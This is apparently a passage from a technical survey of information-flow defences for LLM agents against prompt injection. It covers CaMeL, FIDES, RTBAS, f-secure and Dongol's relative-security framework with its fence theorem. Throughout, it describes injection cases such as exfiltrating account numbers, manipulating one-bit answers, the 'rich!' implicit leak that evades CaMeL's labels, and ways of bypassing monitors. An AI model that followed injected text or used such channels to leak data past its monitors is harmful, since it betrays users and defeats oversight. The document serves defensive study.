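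CaMeL's interpreter attaches a label, which the CaMeL literature calls a capability, to every value in the program. Nikolaou and colleagues describe two fields in each label. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* lists who may see it. For example, the permitted readers of a private calendar event depend on the user and the people invited. The event's description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

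The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others. In the reminder program, `email` is untrusted because it may contain an outsider's text. `address` is untrusted too, because the quarantined model produced it from `email`. The interpreter labels `address` untrusted without examining how the model chose it. The subject and body are trusted, because the privileged model wrote them using only the user's request.

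Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. In CaMeL, a policy is a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce one that lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A similar policy for email might look like this:

```
def check_send_email(args):
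    if is_trusted(args["recipient"]):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The recipient comes from untrusted data.")
```

When the reminder program reaches `send_email`, the policy denies the call because the recipient is untrusted, so the interpreter does not send the message. The wording of the attacker's email doesn't affect this decision, because the policy checks where the address came from.

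The same policy would refuse Bob's real address, which also comes from the email, because a label records only a value's origin, not whether it is correct. Willison therefore describes a more flexible rule that lets the agent write freely to addresses the user already trusts but requires approval for unknown ones. *PolicySniff* (2026), a paper on inferring an agent's policies from its use of shared hardware, also notes that CaMeL can request confirmation when a data flow breaks a policy. Asking for confirmation lets legitimate requests proceed but relies on a person to notice a bad address.

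*Readers* protects against a different mistake, in which the agent sends private data to someone who should not have it. A policy can check that the recipient is a permitted reader of everything in the message. If a confidential document lists only the finance team as readers, the interpreter can refuse to email it to Bob even when his address is genuine. Foerster and colleagues explain that such a policy also blocks sending private data to an address that a quarantined model took from an injected document, because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

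With suitable policies, labels can stop the theft that separation alone permits, but they do not ensure that a message's content is accurate. In the schedule example, John Doe's address comes from the user and passes the recipient check, yet an injection can still alter the body, as it can under plan-then-execute. A policy could block any email with an untrusted body, but the agent could then never email anyone a summary of text an outsider wrote.

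Whether a call happens can also leak information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give the example of a program that emails an attacker the word "rich!" only if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. The email's arrival reveals that the balance is above the threshold, even though the email doesn't contain the balance. CaMeL blocks this program because it treats a call made under a condition as depending on the data in that condition. *PolicySniff* attributes this kind of tracking to CaMeL's strict mode.

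Garby and colleagues also found a version that CaMeL does not block. The program sets a variable called `rich` to true, uses a second variable to change it to false only if the balance is low, and then sends the email if `rich` is true. CaMeL updates the label on `rich` only when the program assigns it a new value. If the balance is high, the program skips that assignment, so `rich` keeps its original public label even though its value now reveals the secret. The interpreter therefore treats the condition for sending the email as public and allows the email.

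This gap shows that CaMeL's tracking is incomplete, but an outsider would find it hard to exploit. The privileged model writes the program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so a line hidden in an email cannot add the leaking code. An attacker would need to get instructions to the privileged model, for instance through text that the user pastes into the request or through another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that when one CaMeL agent puts retrieved text into its instructions to a second, the second agent's privileged model treats that text as a trusted request.

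## Tracking trust and secrecy with labels

CaMeL uses labels to apply information-flow control, a technique for stopping secrets from leaking through ordinary programs. Dorothy Denning published its standard mathematical form in 1976. With this technique, a system labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect.

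CaMeL tracks labels through a program that is complete before the agent reads anything. FIDES, a Microsoft system from Costa and colleagues, tracks them in an ordinary agent loop, where the planner chooses one call at a time. Because each result can influence the planner's next call, FIDES also has to track what the planner has read.

### Labels and the join rule

An integrity label says whether data is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label says whether it is public or secret. Each pair is ordered from less to more restricted. Data that is both trusted and public can go anywhere. Untrusted data must not reach places that require trusted data, and secret data must not reach the public.

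The two labels give four combinations. Trusted public data is the least restricted, and untrusted secret data is the most restricted. Trusted secret data and untrusted public data lie between them, and neither is more restricted than the other.

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

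```
trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
public  ⊔ secret    = secret
(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)
```

In the last line, an agent merges a private salary file with a stranger's web page. The merged document may contain both secrets and an injection, so both restrictions apply. A set of labels with an order and this kind of join is called a lattice (strictly, a join semi-lattice).

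"Secret" is too coarse for an office, where each document has its own audience. The label can instead be the set of people allowed to read the data. Suppose A, B and C may read document x, while B, C and D may read document y. An agent writes a summary of both. A reader of the summary may learn things from x and from y, so only people with access to both documents should see it:

```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
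```

A loses access because A may not read y, and D loses access because D may not read x. A smaller set of readers is a tighter restriction, so a join can never add readers. If two documents have no reader in common, nobody may read a text derived from both.

Integrity labels can also be sets of the people who could have written the data, and their join is the union of those sets. If A, B and C can write to x, and B, C and D can write to y, any of the four could have influenced a summary of both. Some systems, such as *SPA*, reverse the integrity order and put the most trusted data at the top, but combined data is still only as trustworthy as its least trusted source.

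### How reading taints the planner

In a conventional program, code can track each value from one operation to the next. Code can't track values through a language model this way, because any word in the input might have affected any word of the output. FIDES therefore labels the model's output with the join of the labels of everything in its input.

The planner's context, which is all the text currently given to it, starts out trusted and public because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Once a stranger's email enters the context, the context and every tool call the planner then requests become untrusted. Costa and colleagues call this context tainted. It stays tainted even if the email was harmless and the next call is unrelated to the email.

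*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same rule to programs written by agents. After a program fetches a page from phony.com, its current label records that site as an influence. If the program then tries to write somewhere that only the user may influence, the attempt causes an error.

This rule is safe but imprecise. An agent that reads from many different sources soon has a context so restricted that it can do almost nothing. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this label creep and warn that it would overwhelm users with requests for confirmation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term label explosion for the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

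### The FIDES loop

FIDES limits taint by hiding data from the planner until the planner needs it. Tools label their results, either as a whole or field by field. In an email, for example, the sender's address might be trusted because a mail server has authenticated it, while the body is untrusted. If adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields directly.

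This differs from Willison's dual LLM pattern, which puts every tool result in a variable. Costa and colleagues show how much a planner can do with partly hidden results, using a simpler version of FIDES that has no quarantined model. The user asked the planner to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The channel names were untrusted, so the planner received variables in their place. It passed each variable to the tool that reads a channel's messages. The text, sender and recipient of each message were also in variables, but the planner could count the messages. The tool returned an empty list for one channel, and the planner added Alice to that channel without seeing its name.

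Counting worked because the length of the list was visible. Even when the fields are hidden, anyone who can post in a channel can change that length, and so change which channel Alice joins.

FIDES gives the planner two tools for examining a variable's contents. One of them, `inspect`, copies the contents into the planner's context. The planner can then reason about the text directly, but the context takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later calls. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL has no equivalent because its plan cannot depend on results obtained during the run.

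The other tool, `query_llm`, sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of the labels on the context and all the variables used. The planner's context does not change. *Twin Agent* (2026), a paper on passing compressed information between separated agents, classifies FIDES as an extension of strict privilege separation because the planner can receive a restricted form of the untrusted data.

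When FIDES fills in the variables in a requested call, each argument keeps its own label, and the call itself gets the label of the context in which the planner chose it. So an email can have an untrusted body even though the decision to send it was trusted. FIDES checks these labels against the tool's policy and runs the call only if the policy allows it. In the tests, when FIDES refused a call, it returned an error message and the planner could try something else. FIDES reveals a restriction to the planner only by refusing a call, whereas Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, describes the policies to the planner beforehand.

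After a call runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Data that the tool writes gets the same label, so if the agent copies a stranger's email into a file, the file is still untrusted when the agent opens it later. Zhong and colleagues show how a secret can leak if a tool ignores this rule. In their example, one tool may send private messages, and another returns the user's sent messages labelled as public. An agent could message the user a secret, read it back from the sent folder, and then share it with anyone.

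Microsoft has since released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or restricted to particular users.

### Trusted action and permitted flow

Labels have no effect until a policy uses them. Costa and colleagues define two basic policies, which Kolluri and colleagues later named trusted action and permitted flow.

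The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the planner chose it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are also trusted. It suits consequential actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, because an attacker cannot have prompted the call if the planner's context contains no untrusted text.

Permitted flow applies to calls that send data out. Such a call may run only if every recipient is a permitted reader of the data. For the summary with readers {B, C}, an email to B passes and an email to A fails.

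Permitted flow allows a call that an attacker suggested if every recipient may already read the data, so it does not prevent injection. In some of Costa and colleagues' tests, an injection could make the agent post to a Slack channel whose members all had access to the information. The policy limits the damage to messages that reveal nothing new to their recipients. The tested version also blocked any outgoing message with an untrusted link, because opening the link could send data to whoever controls the site.

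A developer can require both policies for the strongest protection. Kolluri and colleagues require tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two. If the context is trusted, the agent may send a confidential document to someone who isn't on the document's list of readers, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. If the context is tainted, the agent may send data only to people who can already read it. Researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker cannot influence the decision to release a secret.

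Both policies track data that the agent puts into a call. Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee called explicit secrecy, which does not cover what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes.

The protection from trusted action also depends on which arguments it checks. Costa and colleagues' general definition requires every argument to be trusted. For tools that send money and change passwords, they tested a weaker version that checks only the context in which the planner chose the call. If a quarantined model extracts the account number from an altered invoice, this version allows the payment, because the planner never reads the invoice and its decision to pay is therefore trusted.

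Requiring a trusted account number would stop the attack but also block genuine invoices, just as CaMeL's recipient policy blocks Bob's real address. The general definition would also have blocked adding Alice to the empty Slack channel, because the channel's name was untrusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' formulation, the developer chooses which arguments must be trusted.

### Summarising three emails

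Costa and colleagues compare planners on a request to summarise the top three emails, which are untrusted, and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They judge each plan by an informal version of trusted action, which requires the model to generate each tool call from trusted inputs.

| Planner | Calls it makes | What it has read when it requests the message | Satisfies the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
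| Basic | Read three emails; send its own summary | All three emails | No |
| Variable-passing | Read three emails into a variable; inspect the variable; send its own summary | All three emails | No |
| Variable-passing with a quarantined model | Read three emails into a variable; have the quarantined model summarise them into a second variable; send the second variable | Only the names of the variables | Yes |

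The basic planner writes the summary itself, so the emails are in its context when it asks to send the message. The call may be what the user wanted, but it gets the same label as a call prompted by an injection, so the policy blocks it.

Variables help only when the planner can use the data without inspecting it. If the user had asked for the emails themselves, the variable-passing planner could have forwarded them unread, and the policy would have allowed it. But to write a summary, the planner has to inspect the emails, which taints its context just as reading them directly would.

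With a quarantined model, the planner uses only the user's request to decide to send the message and to get the colleague's name. An injection can still damage the summary. For example, Costa and colleagues describe an email with instructions to leave the summary empty.

Permitted flow can give a different result for the same plans. Suppose the first email went between the user, Ann and Bob, the second between the user, Bob and Carol, and the third between the user and Bob. Joining the emails' labels leaves only the user and Bob as permitted readers of the summary. If the colleague is Bob, the message satisfies permitted flow under all three planners, because Bob has already received everything in it. A system that allows any message satisfying either policy would therefore let even the basic planner send it. An injection could also make that planner send Bob a different message, but only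 one containing information he already has access to.

If the colleague is Ann, the message fails permitted flow, because she never received the second or third email. Of the three planners, only the one with a quarantined model can still send it under the looser rule, because its decision was trusted and the user asked for Ann by name.

### Limiting how much an answer can carry

A planner can easily pass along a quarantined model's answer without reading it, but sometimes it must read the answer to choose its next call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The planner needs some information from the emails to choose whether to create the event, which makes the task data-dependent.

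The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, specifies a Boolean answer, and inspects only that answer. If it is true, a second query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planner passes unread to the calendar tool.

FIDES can enforce the format with constrained decoding. At each step, the software running the model restricts it to tokens that fit the format. Even if the quarantined model follows an injection, it can only answer a Boolean question with true or false.

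The answer is still untrusted, and strictly the planner breaks the trusted-action rule if it reads the answer and then creates the event. To allow an exception, FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label. The types form a lattice of their own, ordered by how much information they can carry:

| Type | Possible answers | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice from a fixed list of k options | k | log₂ k bits; 3 bits for eight options |
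| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A policy can then allow a consequential action influenced by an untrusted Boolean but refuse one influenced by untrusted free text, because a single true or false value cannot contain an injected instruction. Similarly, one Boolean can reveal only one bit of a confidential file.

One bit can still decide something important. In another of Costa and colleagues' runs, a user asked the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book it for given dates if its rating was above 4. The planner had a quarantined model examine the reviews, inspected the resulting variable, which contained "true", and made the booking. An attacker could post a review meant to turn a "false" into a "true", and if it worked, the user would pay for a hotel they did not want. The review could not change the hotel or the dates, because those came from the user's request.

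Repeated queries weaken the limit. If the planner asks ten yes-or-no questions about an attacker's text, the answers can form 1,024 (2¹⁰) different patterns, and an attacker who controls all ten answers can choose any of them. Such queries can also reveal a secret, since fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN among 10,000 possibilities.

FIDES's type labels do not add up these bits. Joining two Boolean labels gives another Boolean label, so the context has the same type label after ten answers as after one. A policy that accepts untrusted Booleans would accept all ten.

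However, the planner writes the questions without having read any untrusted free text, so the attacker cannot choose them. An attacker who controls ten yes-or-no answers can pick among 1,024 paths, but each is a path the planner would take if it believed those answers. The questions therefore determine how harmful the worst path is. Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model choose from a list of actions such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. An attacker who controls that one choice can make the planner start forwarding email.

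A developer could cap the total number of bits of untrusted data that the planner sees. Costa and colleagues note that the loop can keep a record of earlier labels and actions for policies to check, and a policy could use this record to count those bits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a finer measure from quantitative information flow, in which each output's labels estimate how much information it carries about each source. The FIDES tests included neither idea. They also did not use constrained decoding, because Costa and colleagues found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the results do not show how much protection typed answers give against attacks.

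### f-secure and RTBAS

Information-flow control for agents predates FIDES. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) proposed a design called f-secure in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. A planner writes one structured step at a time, and a separate executor carries it out. A security monitor stores the result and shows the planner only the trusted parts. The planner can still pass the untrusted parts to a later step by reference.

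In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The monitor checks each email separately. It passes on the coworkers' emails and withholds the attacker's, so the planner can see that one budget is over the limit and send the notification. If the monitor had checked the search result as a whole, it would have had to withhold all three emails.

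The monitor also applies the join rule to files. When the agent appends an outside medical study to a trusted file of clinical notes, the merged file becomes untrusted. The planner can have the file emailed to a doctor but cannot read it.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model of the system, untrusted data does not change the probability of any sequence of steps. Costa and colleagues object that the practical version still lets untrusted data have some indirect influence. One possible route is text that makes a step fail, because the planner then writes a new step, which can alter the plan. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their threat model.

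In a benchmark of simulated injections run with four models, 17% to 52% of the basic attacks succeeded without f-secure, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. All the tool outputs in the benchmark were labelled untrusted, so the planner never saw any attack text. The test shows that the monitor withheld untrusted data as intended, but not how well the system works when some data is trusted and some is not. Unlike FIDES, f-secure labels only integrity, and its planner cannot choose to inspect untrusted data and accept the resulting restrictions.

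RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues developed in parallel with FIDES, keeps the ordinary conversation but blanks out parts of it. Before the model chooses its next tool call, a screener picks the parts that the next step depends on. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything whose label exceeds the joined label. If the resulting call breaks the policy, the user has to confirm it.

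Suppose the user asks the agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list comes from an untrusted website, so RTBAS requires the user to confirm the purchase. If the user then asks the agent to send a friend $20, the screener should identify the recipe as irrelevant. RTBAS then removes it from the model's input, and the payment can go ahead without confirmation because the remaining context is trusted.

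The screener is either a language model or a small neural network that analyzes which parts of the input another model attends to. Both make mistakes, but Zhong and colleagues argue that these cannot break the policy, because the model never receives text more restricted than the label on its call. If the screener misses the recipe, RTBAS hides it and the agent lacks the information it needs to make the purchase. If the screener wrongly includes the recipe when the user wants to pay a friend, the user gets an unnecessary request for confirmation.

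In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies. With no attack present, it lowered task completion by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the neural network. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on what a website says, completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively. Zhong and colleagues skipped every call that broke a policy instead of asking a user, so the completion figures don't include tasks that would have succeeded with a user's approval. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the running time and the cost.

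### Where the labels come from

All of these designs assume that the data is labelled correctly. Some labels are easy to derive. For example, Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although they point out that someone may have shared it more widely.

Integrity is harder to judge. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. If any attack used the body of an email, for example, they marked all email bodies. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every place where the benchmark put an attack. A developer labelling a real mailbox does not know in advance where attackers will write.

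Labelling text by its sender can also mark untrusted text as trusted. Wu and colleagues' configuration trusts messages from coworkers, so if a coworker pasted a stranger's text into an email, any injection in it would reach the planner. Similarly, in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, Zhong and colleagues labelled some text as trusted because the user wrote it, but it contained a possible injection, which RTBAS did not track.

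Labelling too much as untrusted is safer but makes the agent less useful. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted if an injection detector finds nothing wrong with it. But they caution against relying too heavily on such detectors, because if an attacker fools the detector, later policy checks will treat the attacker's text as trusted.

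## What the guarantees say and what they leave out

The designs described so far offer different guarantees, even when their developers use similar words for them. Most amount to one of four properties. Control-flow integrity limits the actions that untrusted text can cause. Noninterference, explicit secrecy and relative security limit what an attacker can learn about the user's data.

### Control-flow integrity

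An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot make it take an action outside the plan it fixed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe plan-then-execute as a form of this protection, without stating it formally. If the plan is a program, untrusted data may still affect which of its existing branches runs. The property restricts which calls the agent makes but not the values passed in them, so a calendar entry written by an outsider can still change the content of the email the agent sends to John Doe.

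Control-flow integrity also does not limit what the plan discloses. A plan that sends the user's tax return to a stranger satisfies the property if the planner wrote it before the agent read any untrusted data.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. Applied to confidentiality, it means nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. To state this formally for a run r of the agent, let Sec(r) be the secrets, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies (such as emails), and Obs(r) what the attacker sees (such as replies).

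```
For all runs r₁ and r₂:
    if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂), then Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂)
```

Noninterference compares two runs of an agent that may have different secrets. If the attacker sends the same emails in both runs, the agent must send back the same replies. Noninterference can also protect the agent's actions from untrusted data. Wu and colleagues prove it in this sense for f-secure, showing that untrusted data does not change the probability of any sequence of steps.

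Many useful agents violate noninterference. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times, whoever sends them. If the user is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in another, an attacker who sends the same request both times gets two different replies. The assistant has done what the user wanted, but its replies depend on a secret. To satisfy noninterference, it would have to send the same reply whatever was in the calendar.

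A developer can make an exception, known as declassification, by writing a policy that names what the agent may release. But each task needs its own policy, and the policy describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds to it. Costa and colleagues also consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because enforcing it would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after a call that might have read a secret.

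Garby and colleagues show that a system can enforce noninterference. They prove a version of it for their whole agent language, including agents that generate code, and a proof checker has verified the theorem. The verified interpreter is the program that calls the model, so every agent it runs has the guarantee. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the theorem is about probabilities. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a run finishes. A variant of the theorem holds even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

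Noninterference rules out a program that emails an attacker only if the user's bank balance is high. It also rules out a calendar assistant's replies to strangers unless the developer makes an exception. Garby and colleagues criticise the leading systems because such exceptions are hard to audit.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property, explicit secrecy, for FIDES. It restricts which secrets an agent can copy into public places, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of actions.

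The definition treats everything that tools can read and write as a datastore, d. Two datastores are equivalent, written d₁ ≈ d₂, if their public contents are the same. Each run follows a path of steps, and a function g summarises what that path does to the datastore.

```
If a run starting from d₁ follows a path with effect g, then
    for every d₂ with d₁ ≈ d₂:   g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)
```

If the path from one run is repeated on a datastore that starts with the same public contents but different secrets, both runs must end with the same public contents.

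A conventional program that copies a bank balance into a public message violates explicit secrecy, because repeating the same copy with a different balance produces a different message. A program that sends the word "rich!" only when the balance is high satisfies it. The path that sends the message always sends the same text, and the other path sends nothing. Explicit secrecy compares each path only with itself, so it doesn't detect that the presence or absence of a message reveals whether the balance is high.

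Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from it. They consider this a practical compromise and point out that the same one was made in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones.

The formal definition of explicit secrecy is weaker still in one respect. It treats the planner's conversation as part of the program rather than the datastore, so the exact text the planner puts into a call is part of the path. Suppose the planner reads a balance of $5,000 and emails that figure to a stranger. Repeating the path would send "$5,000" again even if the balance had changed, so the run satisfies the definition. FIDES's permitted-flow policy is stricter than the definition and would refuse the email, because the figure carries the balance's label and the stranger is not a permitted reader.

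### Relative security

Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey proposes a framework, PlanTERS, that can accept the calendar assistant without a release policy. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Anything the reference agent discloses counts as part of the task. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection lets the attacker tell apart only secrets that they could also tell apart by interacting with the reference agent.

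Dongol took the idea from research on processors that sometimes execute instructions early, based on a guess, and can leak data as a result. Researchers had compared such a processor with one that executes every instruction in order.

The definition builds on the idea of a leak, which is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but sees different results:

```
leak(r₁, r₂, s₁, s₂) means:
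    Sec(r₁) = s₁,  Sec(r₂) = s₂,
    Act(r₁) = Act(r₂),  Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Relative security:
    for every leak(r₁, r₂, s₁, s₂) of the real agent,
    the reference agent has runs v₁, v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, s₁, s₂)
```

Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real run it matches. The attacker's emails may be different.

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents, each built to isolate one security question. In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The plan sends nothing out, but the agent has a tool for fetching web pages. If the model follows an instruction in the email, it can use that tool to send the account number to the attacker. The attacker then sees different requests for different account numbers. The reference agent makes no requests,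 so Leaky Summariser is not relatively secure.

In Fenced Summariser, the monitor revokes the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model can still request the injected call, but the monitor blocks it, and the agent is relatively secure. Dongol notes that this matches FIDES's trusted-action policy with a single label for the whole context.

In Meeting Reply, an attacker sends the calendar assistant an email that is not a meeting request but tells it to send the calendar, and the model does so. This satisfies relative security even though the agent acted without a valid request, because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by sending a genuine meeting request. In Reset Code, the assistant also has access to a private reset code, and an injection makes it include the code in its reply. This violates relative security because no email would make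 the reference agent reveal the code.

The favourable verdict on Meeting Reply covers only the one injection that Dongol modelled. In Reset Code, a different injection can break a similar agent that has access to another secret.

Relative security has a loophole because it lets the reference agent use a different email for each pair of secrets. Suppose an agent is meant to accept one guess at Alice's PIN and reply whether it is correct, but an injection makes it send the whole PIN. For any two PINs, the attacker could have told them apart by sending the reference agent one of them as a guess. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, although it revealed the whole PIN and the reference agent would have given only a single yes or no. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails because the reference agent's input can depend on what the attacker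 sent but not on the secrets.

Relative security also doesn't limit what the plan discloses by design. A developer can establish such a limit for the reference agent, for example by showing that it reveals nothing beyond the calendar. Dongol proves that the same limit holds for the real agent if that agent is relatively secure.

A monitor that refuses every call trivially passes the comparison, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities. Dongol therefore warns that developers must check task completion separately.

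Tightening a monitor can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the plan emails a report to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same report in a web request. The agent passes because the reference agent also discloses the report. If the developer then tightens the monitor by revoking the email tool, the reference agent discloses nothing, so the web request counts as a leak.

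### The fence theorem

Dongol calls the withdrawal of tools a fence. In three of his examples, the plan itself raises the fence by calling a lock, which disables sending for the rest of the run:

| Agent | When it locks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | An injected call can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle Fence | After reading the email but before reading the secret | An injected call can send private data already in memory |
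| Early Fence | Before reading the email | Relatively secure against every injection that makes a single call |

An agent often starts with data from an earlier session, and Middle Fence leaves that data exposed from the moment the email enters the model's context. Middle Fence appears safe if one considers only the secret that the plan reads later.

The fence theorem generalises Early Fence to a monitor that revokes tools automatically at the first untrusted read. Whatever the plan, and however the attacker words the injection, the agent is relatively secure under these conditions:

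- The fence revokes every tool that an injection could call.
- No later input, even a trusted one, gives a revoked tool back.
- Each injection makes the model issue a single tool call.
- The model's decisions about when to obey follow a schedule fixed in advance, and do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls.
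- The run ends. For a run that may continue forever, the model must not keep obeying injections without end.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the model makes an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it while the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both runs. The attacker cannot see the refusal or the wait, so the runs look the same to the attacker. Because the reference agent receives the same emails as the real one, the proof also establishes uniform relative security.

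Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem. Dongol generated the proofs with help from Claude Code and checked the paper's definitions and theorems against the Isabelle versions. The conclusion therefore follows from the theorem's conditions, but those conditions may not describe a real agent.

Two of the conditions are hard to guarantee. A language model does not obey instructions on a fixed schedule, and if it reads a secret and an injection together, the secret can affect whether it obeys the injection. An injection may also do more than make one call. In Poisoned Variable, an injected program makes no calls but overwrites a variable with a secret, and the plan then sends that variable. The fence cannot stop this leak, because the plan's own call carries the secret. Dongol proves a second theorem for injected programs, but it requires the system to discard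 anything those programs write and the fence to cover reads as well as calls.

Restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text can also block tasks the user asked for. Dongol models the attack on GitHub's MCP tool, in which a bug report led an agent to publish private data in a pull request. Revoking the agent's ability to create pull requests once it had read a bug report would have stopped the leak. However, the user had asked the agent to deal with the open bug reports, which may require a pull request that the same restriction would block.

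An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools restored between emails. Restoring them while an old email is still in the model's context allows a leak, so Dongol's session fence restores them only when the model starts a new session with an empty context.

### Verdicts on dual-LLM agents

For dual-LLM agents, PlanTERS assumes an attacker who chooses the quarantined model's answers. Dongol considers three such agents, each with a single fixed plan.

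Untagged Dual LLM reads Alice's private notes and an email from the attacker. It has the quarantined model write a reply based on both, then sends that reply to the attacker. Without an injection, the reply depends only on the email, but an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes. The agent then leaks them even though it makes exactly the calls in its plan. The leak depends on the plan giving the notes to the same model that reads the attacker's text.

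Tagged Dual LLM adds labels like CaMeL's. The notes are private, so any answer based on them is also private, and the monitor blocks it. This makes the agent relatively secure whatever the quarantined model answers. But the monitor also blocks the legitimate reply, so the agent never completes its task. If the attacker can see the contents of blocked requests, for example in an error log, the agent still leaks private data. Seeing only which tool the monitor blocked does no harm in this case.

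Tagged Branch uses the same labels and monitor, but its plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, rather than the answer itself. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor allows either message. An attacker who manipulates the answer can make the agent send 1 only when the notes contain particular content, and so learn something about the notes.

Dongol modelled the labels on CaMeL's normal mode, not on its strict mode, which is designed to close this channel. These verdicts apply to his small agents and are not a test of CaMeL itself.

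The same agent can satisfy some of the four properties and violate others. In the table below, the results for noninterference, explicit secrecy and relative security come from Dongol, and those for control-flow integrity follow from its definition.

| Property | Meeting Reply, with an injected request for the calendar | Reset Code, with an injected request for the code | Tagged Branch, with a manipulated answer |
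|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow integrity | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Noninterference | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Explicit secrecy | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Relative security | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Like the program that sends "rich!", Tagged Branch satisfies explicit secrecy because its message does not contain the secret. It has control-flow integrity because both branches were in the plan.

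### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a trusted planner. PlanTERS also assumes that the planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. It does not cover agents such as FIDES, whose model chooses each call as it goes, because the reference agent in its comparison would have no fixed plan to follow.

Labels must also be correct. FIDES relies on correct labels for the original data and on a complete declaration of what each tool may read or write. If a developer forgets to declare that a tool reads a private file, the tool's result can receive a label that is too permissive, and every later check will rely on that label. PlanTERS similarly assumes that the attacker cannot write to sources that the agent treats as trusted. Dongol points out that a calendar open to outsiders' invitations does not meet this assumption, so the schedule assistant would violate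 it if its developer marked the calendar as trusted.

The proofs show that the monitor will apply a policy, not that the policy is a good one. If the policy permits payments to any account, even a reliable monitor will allow a payment to an attacker.

Finally, the model must not be able to bypass the interpreter or the monitor. Every tool call, including those requested in parallel, and every read of untrusted data must go through the monitor. AgentDojo's test program meets this requirement because it executes every call itself and can check each one first. Dongol gives examples of agents that break the assumptions, including one with a browser that the monitor does not control and one that carries remembered text between sessions. Displaying a reply can also break them if the reply contains an image that the user's device loads from the attacker's server.

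### What the proofs exclude

None of the four properties ensures that what an agent writes is accurate. An injection can change the text of an email to the right person, or make a summary leave out something important, without changing a tool call or revealing a secret. Costa and colleagues call these text-to-text attacks. FIDES's standard algorithm checks policies only before tool calls and treats the final reply to the user as harmless, but Costa and colleagues note that a developer can also check the reply where that assumption is unsafe.

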